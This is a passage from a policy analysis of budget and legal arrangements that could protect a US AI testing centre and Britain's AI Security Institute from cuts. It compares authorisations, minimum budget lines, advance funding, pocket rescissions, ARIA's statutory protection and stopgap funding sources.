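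We can also learn less from small incidents with AI than from those with aircraft. A sensor that fails on one airliner can fail in the same way on the next, but a stronger AI model may behave in ways that weaker ones never did. For some dangers, such as a model helping to make a pandemic virus, the first accident could be one of the worst. Near misses would help, but only if somebody studies them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found that aviation authorities already had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport since October 2021.

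AI centres can show a danger before anyone suffers from it, which is an advantage over other agencies that prevent rare disasters. A simulated attack led British ministers to write to company boards eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Published test results could remind voters and legislators every few months what they are paying for, which would support an AI centre's budget somewhat as crashes support the NTSB's. A centre that can't publish loses that support, so the US centre's silence in 2026 threatens its funding as well as its recruitment.

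## Which budget arrangements make a commitment last?

No arrangement can stop a later legislature from cutting a budget, but some make the cut slower or more visible. A larger authorisation would do little by itself to protect the US centre's funding. A minimum sum for the centre in each year's appropriation would protect it better, especially if the centre had several years to spend the money. Even then, the White House might not release the money. In September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, President Trump moved to cancel $810 million that Congress had approved.

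| Device | What it protects against | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | A minister closing or renaming the body | The legislature, with another law |
| Multi-year authorisation | Procedural objections to funding the body | Appropriators, by providing less |
| Named budget line with a minimum | Agency heads moving the money elsewhere | Congress, in the next year's bill |
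| Money that does not expire | Losing what is unspent at the end of the year | Congress, by taking back the balance |
| Advance funding | Late or smaller budgets in later years | Congress, by taking the money back or not renewing it |
| Mandatory funding | The yearly vote | Congress, by changing the law or capping withdrawals |
| Multi-year spending review | Yearly bargaining with the Treasury | Ministers, by changing the plan |
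| Independent legal status | Ministers running the body's work or closing it suddenly | Parliament, by repealing the law, or ministers, by cutting the grant |

### A target with no money behind it

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year. Its *Funding Recommendation Table* rises from $2 billion for fiscal 2022 to $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That was about a fifth of the target for that year.

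The commission could only recommend, and it described the sums in its table as "initial estimates". It had more success with computer chips. It asked for $15 billion in grants to manufacturers, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion. Chip companies had lobbied for the money and had factories ready to build. The same act authorised about $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2026 but did not provide it. Congress later appropriated $8.75 billion, about half that amount, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

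### Creating the body and authorising its money

A founding statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the US centre with a memo. It would not stop a secretary from leaving posts empty, and it would not provide money. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 without repealing the statute that created it. The current bill to establish the centre, H.R. 9363, will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

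A multi-year authorisation is the weakest of the American arrangements for making a commitment last. It removes one obstacle, because House rules let a member object to funding a programme that no law has authorised, but the House often waives that rule. It also sets a funding level that supporters can cite, though a low one helps their opponents.

The FAS memo proposes a five-year authorisation with milestones, followed by a permanent one for the centre's core functions. It also proposes a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, and the appropriation matters most.

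### Reserving the money

Small differences in wording determine how well a budget line protects a programme. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the draft bill for fiscal 2027, would give the Commerce Department's trade agency $590 million, of which "not less than" $16.4 million must go to enforcing certain import duties on China. That minimum would prevent the agency's leaders from spending the $16.4 million on anything else, a protection the US centre lacks.

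A minimum lasts for one year, so Congress has to agree to it again in the next bill. It also makes the centre easier to attack, because an opponent can strike out one line without touching the rest of NIST. And an administration may ignore the minimum. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the Senate committee complains in its 2027 documents for the National Science Foundation (NSF) that the administration ignored earlier limits on cutting NSF's directorates.

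The trade agency's paragraph also lets it spend $102 million until 30 September 2028, a year longer than the rest of its money. Other appropriations stay available until the agency has spent them. Having more time to spend money helps a centre that can't hire as fast as planned, and it removes the pressure to sign poor contracts in September before the money expires. But Congress regularly takes back unspent money to pay for something new.

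Advance funding is a stronger commitment because Congress provides money for several later years in one law. Congress funded BioShield this way for its first ten years, and the 2021 infrastructure law provided about $36.8 billion a year in advance. The infrastructure money ran out on 1 October 2026. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reports that Democrats asked for an extension in the stopgap funding bill and Republicans refused. Programmes that had been secure for several years then faced a sudden drop in funding.

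The executive can also undo advance funding. The CHIPS Act funded a national chip research centre, to be run by a non-profit called Natcast. In August 2025 the Commerce Department, which also oversees the US AI centre, took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, arguing that the previous administration had set it up unlawfully.

Mandatory funding avoids the yearly vote because a permanent law requires the Treasury to pay. Most of it goes to benefits such as Social Security, which have millions of recipients who defend them. Small programmes are less safe from cuts. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a public health fund that was to receive $2 billion a year by 2015. In 2012, Congress took $6.25 billion from the fund's future payments, largely to avoid a cut in doctors' fees.

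A dedicated source of income has similar limits. Fines on federal offenders go into the Crime Victims Fund, but Congress still decides how much the fund may pay out each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes allowing $1.95 billion for 2027. It is worried about the fund's health and has told the Justice Department to remind its lawyers that fines can go into it. An AI testing fund that depended on fines would have the same trouble in any year without a big penalty. User fees are steadier, but agencies usually need Congress's permission to collect and spend those too.

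### Britain's plans and ARIA's ten years

A spending review gives British public bodies several years of planned budgets, but ministers can change the plans. The AI Security Institute's four-year plan lasted about a year before the chancellor announced more money. Ministers could cut the budget just as quickly.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has much stronger protection. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), it is a separate legal body with its own board. Ministers can dissolve it by regulations, without a new act, but not until February 2032, ten years after the law passed. When the bill was introduced, ministers explained that high-risk research "requires patience", according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021).

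The guarantee covers ARIA's existence but not its budget. The secretary of state funds the agency through grants, and the act sets no minimum. A minister who wanted to get rid of ARIA before 2032 could cut its grant to very little. Parliament could also repeal the act at any time, because no British parliament can bind the next one. ARIA also remains under some government control, since ministers can give it directions on national security and DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the Treasury approved, requires it to follow government-wide guidance.

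Nobody has yet tested ARIA's legal protection from closure. The Conservatives created ARIA, and the Labour government that replaced them in 2024 planned to more than double the agency's yearly budget by 2029/30. DSIT also says it will look for chances to increase that budget further. The law may have helped by making closure seem not worth the trouble, or Labour ministers may simply have liked the agency.

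No law establishes the AI Security Institute, so ministers have been able to rename it and move it without asking Parliament. Legal independence would make it harder to close but might reduce its influence, since part of its value comes from working closely with ministers and sharing classified information with them. A short act could keep the institute inside government and still require a vote in Parliament to abolish it.

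### What can go wrong after the vote

Late budgets do the most routine damage, partly because continuing resolutions restrict how agencies can spend money. *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which ended a 43-day government shutdown, provided money "for continuing projects or activities" under the previous year's conditions. Such laws normally also forbid agencies to start work that had no funding the year before, so a centre could keep running its existing tests but not begin building a secure computing site.

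Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap bill. The Senate's August 2026 bill included them for Navy shipbuilding and the FBI's preparations for the 2028 Olympics, according to Roll Call. The administration could have asked for an exception letting the US centre spend at the rate of the president's $27 million request, at very little cost.

The other danger comes from the president. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose that Congress cancel, or rescind, money it has approved. The administration may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does nothing, the administration has to release the money.

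A "pocket rescission" avoids that last step through timing. GAO's *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* defines it as a request made so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money expires before anyone can use it. The president gets the cut even if Congress does nothing. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid this way in 2025, the first use of the tactic in nearly 50 years.

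He made another such request on Friday 25 September 2026, this time covering 11 accounts for domestic programmes, including health, education and housing. The fiscal year ended the following Wednesday, and the House was away until after the November elections.

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concludes that the act allows only temporary withholding, and that a president "may not force the expiration" of money Congress has approved. The White House argues that the act does not expressly forbid pocket rescissions, in which a president withholds money until it expires. GAO's reading fits the text better, because a requirement to release the money would mean little if the administration could wait until nobody could spend it. But the opinion has no practical effect unless GAO sues, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The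 White House budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed the opinion as partisan.

Six states and several groups that receive the money sued. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that a federal judge, Jia Cobb, temporarily stopped $56 million for housing support from expiring on the last night of the fiscal year. That was about 7% of the total. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* says that the courts, GAO and members of both parties all agree the administration is breaking the law. That claim is too strong for pocket rescissions. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation go ahead, partly because the administration had made a good case that the plaintiffs could not sue under the 1974 act. The Court also said its order was not a final ruling.

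If the White House withheld money from the US government's testing centre, it would be hard to find someone who could sue. States and charities that lose grants can at least claim to have been harmed. The losers here would mostly be the centre's own managers, who can't take the president to court. Grants and contracts would give some outsiders a stake, but most of the budget in IFP's plan pays for staff.

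The centre does have one advantage, because NIST can carry its AI money from one year to the next, so the money does not expire on 30 September. This protects it from a pocket rescission, which works only on funds about to expire. Congress could protect other research programmes in the same way by giving them longer to spend their money, even if it never agrees to ban pocket rescissions. Senate negotiators left a ban out of the August stopgap bill, and Democrats want tighter wording in the full-year bills.

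An administration can also do harm by releasing money slowly. To address this, the Senate's draft bills for 2027 would require more reporting on spending plans and, for the National Science Foundation, the timely release of funding opportunities. Reports help Congress notice a delay, but researchers may have taken other jobs by then.

### A $100 million authorisation in a $10 million year

Suppose Obernolte's withdrawn amendment had become law in September 2026, authorising $100 million for the centre in fiscal 2027. Suppose also that Congress funded the whole year with continuing resolutions, as it did in fiscal 2025, instead of passing a full-year budget. The centre would receive money at the fiscal 2026 rate of $10 million a year, or about $27,000 a day.

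| Date | What happens | Money available so far |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | The authorisation becomes law | Nothing |
| 1 October 2026 | Stopgap funding begins | $27,000 |
| 11 December 2026 | Congress extends it to 19 March | $2.0 million |
| 19 March 2027 | Congress extends it to 30 September | $4.7 million |
| 30 September 2027 | The fiscal year ends | $10.0 million |

At IFP's figure of $456,000 per employee, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $100 million for about 219. The authorisation would have had no effect, so the centre would end the year with the same 22 people, or one fewer if pay had gone up.

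For a growing centre, the time limit on the money can matter as much as the amount. Even if Congress provided the full $100 million on 19 March, the centre would have $95 million left for just over six months and would need to hire 197 people. If the new staff started at an even pace, they would work an average of about three months before the year ended. The centre would spend roughly $34 million and have $66 million left over. If the leftover money expired in September, the centre would lose it or rush it into contracts, and a president could cancel it without waiting for Congress. If it stayed available, it would pay for two-thirds of the following year.

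### Stopgap sources for the US centre

IFP lists several places where the centre could find money without a larger appropriation. The biggest is NIST's research account, and IFP estimates that its leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of it. If that share applies to the $843.9 million the laboratories received in 2026, NIST's leaders have discretion over about $590 million. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take an eighth of that amount.

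NIST could transfer the money faster than Congress could pass a bill, but the 2026 statement allows the centre only "up to $10 million". That limit has less force than law, but NIST would risk angering the committees that write its next budget if it ignored it. The money would also come from laboratories that are already facing cuts. A transfer of about $10 million for a few months seems defensible if the committees agree, but a permanent transfer of $74 million does not.

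The Commerce Department also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time costs. It would suit servers, a feasibility study for a secure site or a short surge of work after a major release, but not salaries, because the centre would have to find the money again the next year.

Other agencies could buy tests from the centre under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for work. The Treasury, for example, might pay for a test of how well a model attacks banking software. Such orders would show that somebody in government valued the results. But the buyers would choose the questions, and they could stop buying when their own budgets were tight. IFP doubts that orders from other agencies and borrowed staff would together be enough for even its limited centre.

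The centre's existing loan is no more secure, because the Technology Modernization Fund, which made the loan, itself needed an extension in the September stopgap law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

The last source, the NIST foundation that IFP wants, does not exist yet. The EPIC Act would create it as a non-profit. The bill's Senate sponsors, Coons, Young and colleagues, say in *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* that NIST "lacks the flexibility" to work closely with universities and companies. Rep. Haley Stevens (2025), who introduced the House version with Obernolte, says the foundation would also help companies bring NIST's technology to market.

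The idea has bipartisan support but little momentum. An earlier version passed the House Science Committee within a week of its introduction in June 2024, according to AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024), but got no further. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) lists only the current version's introduction, on 1 April 2025. It too will lapse in January. Even if it passed, IFP would still fund the centre's core work through appropriations, which is sensible given who the most likely donors are.

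### The case against locking money in

Secure funding can make an organisation careless. Managers who know that next year's budget is safe have less reason to drop a failing project, and a programme can hold billions it has no good way to spend, as BioShield did.

AI funding priorities also go out of date quickly. The commission's 2021 table set aside $1.2 million a year for independent centres to test national security AI systems that could affect Americans. ChatGPT did not exist then, and few people expected a government to need a team that could examine a new model within days. If Congress had locked in that table for a decade, general AI research would have received tens of billions of dollars and independent testing almost nothing. A law passed now would contain similar mistakes that nobody can yet identify.

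The objection that protected budgets are undemocratic is harder to answer, because voters who elect a new government expect it to be able to change what the old one paid for. Protecting one budget also pushes cuts onto the unprotected ones, whatever their merits. ARIA's arrangement has another drawback. The government exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which makes it harder for journalists and researchers to find out whether its ten years of protection are producing anything.

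These are good reasons to protect a centre's basic capacity and leave its work programme open. Congress could guarantee enough money for a permanent staff and their computers, and leave the choice of which dangers to study to the director and the yearly budget process. A floor of $27 million, the amount the administration requested, would be tiny by federal standards, and Congress could still debate any increase above it each year.

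Outside review can catch some of the waste. FAS wants GAO to assess the enlarged centre after three years, a separate National Academies study of its technical rigour, and yearly reports to Congress. GAO's auditors can tell whether a centre spent its money properly, but judging whether a test would have caught a dangerous model takes specialists, some of them with security clearances. Three years is a sensible interval for deciding whether to keep the centre, but much too long for deciding which tests to run.

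The Senate Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill already includes some checks. It would have inspectors general review grants and contracts, and would make agencies report any programme that runs more than 10% over its budget. For a $10 million centre, that threshold would be $1 million. Thirty staff using AI agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers did in October would spend that much on computing in 14 working days, so the centre would need to check its computing bill weekly.

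What happens at the review date matters more than when it falls. If funding stops unless Congress renews it, opponents can end it just by delaying the vote, and a centre could close because of an unrelated budget fight. If funding continues at the guaranteed minimum until Congress votes to change it, members who want to cut the centre have to say so in public.
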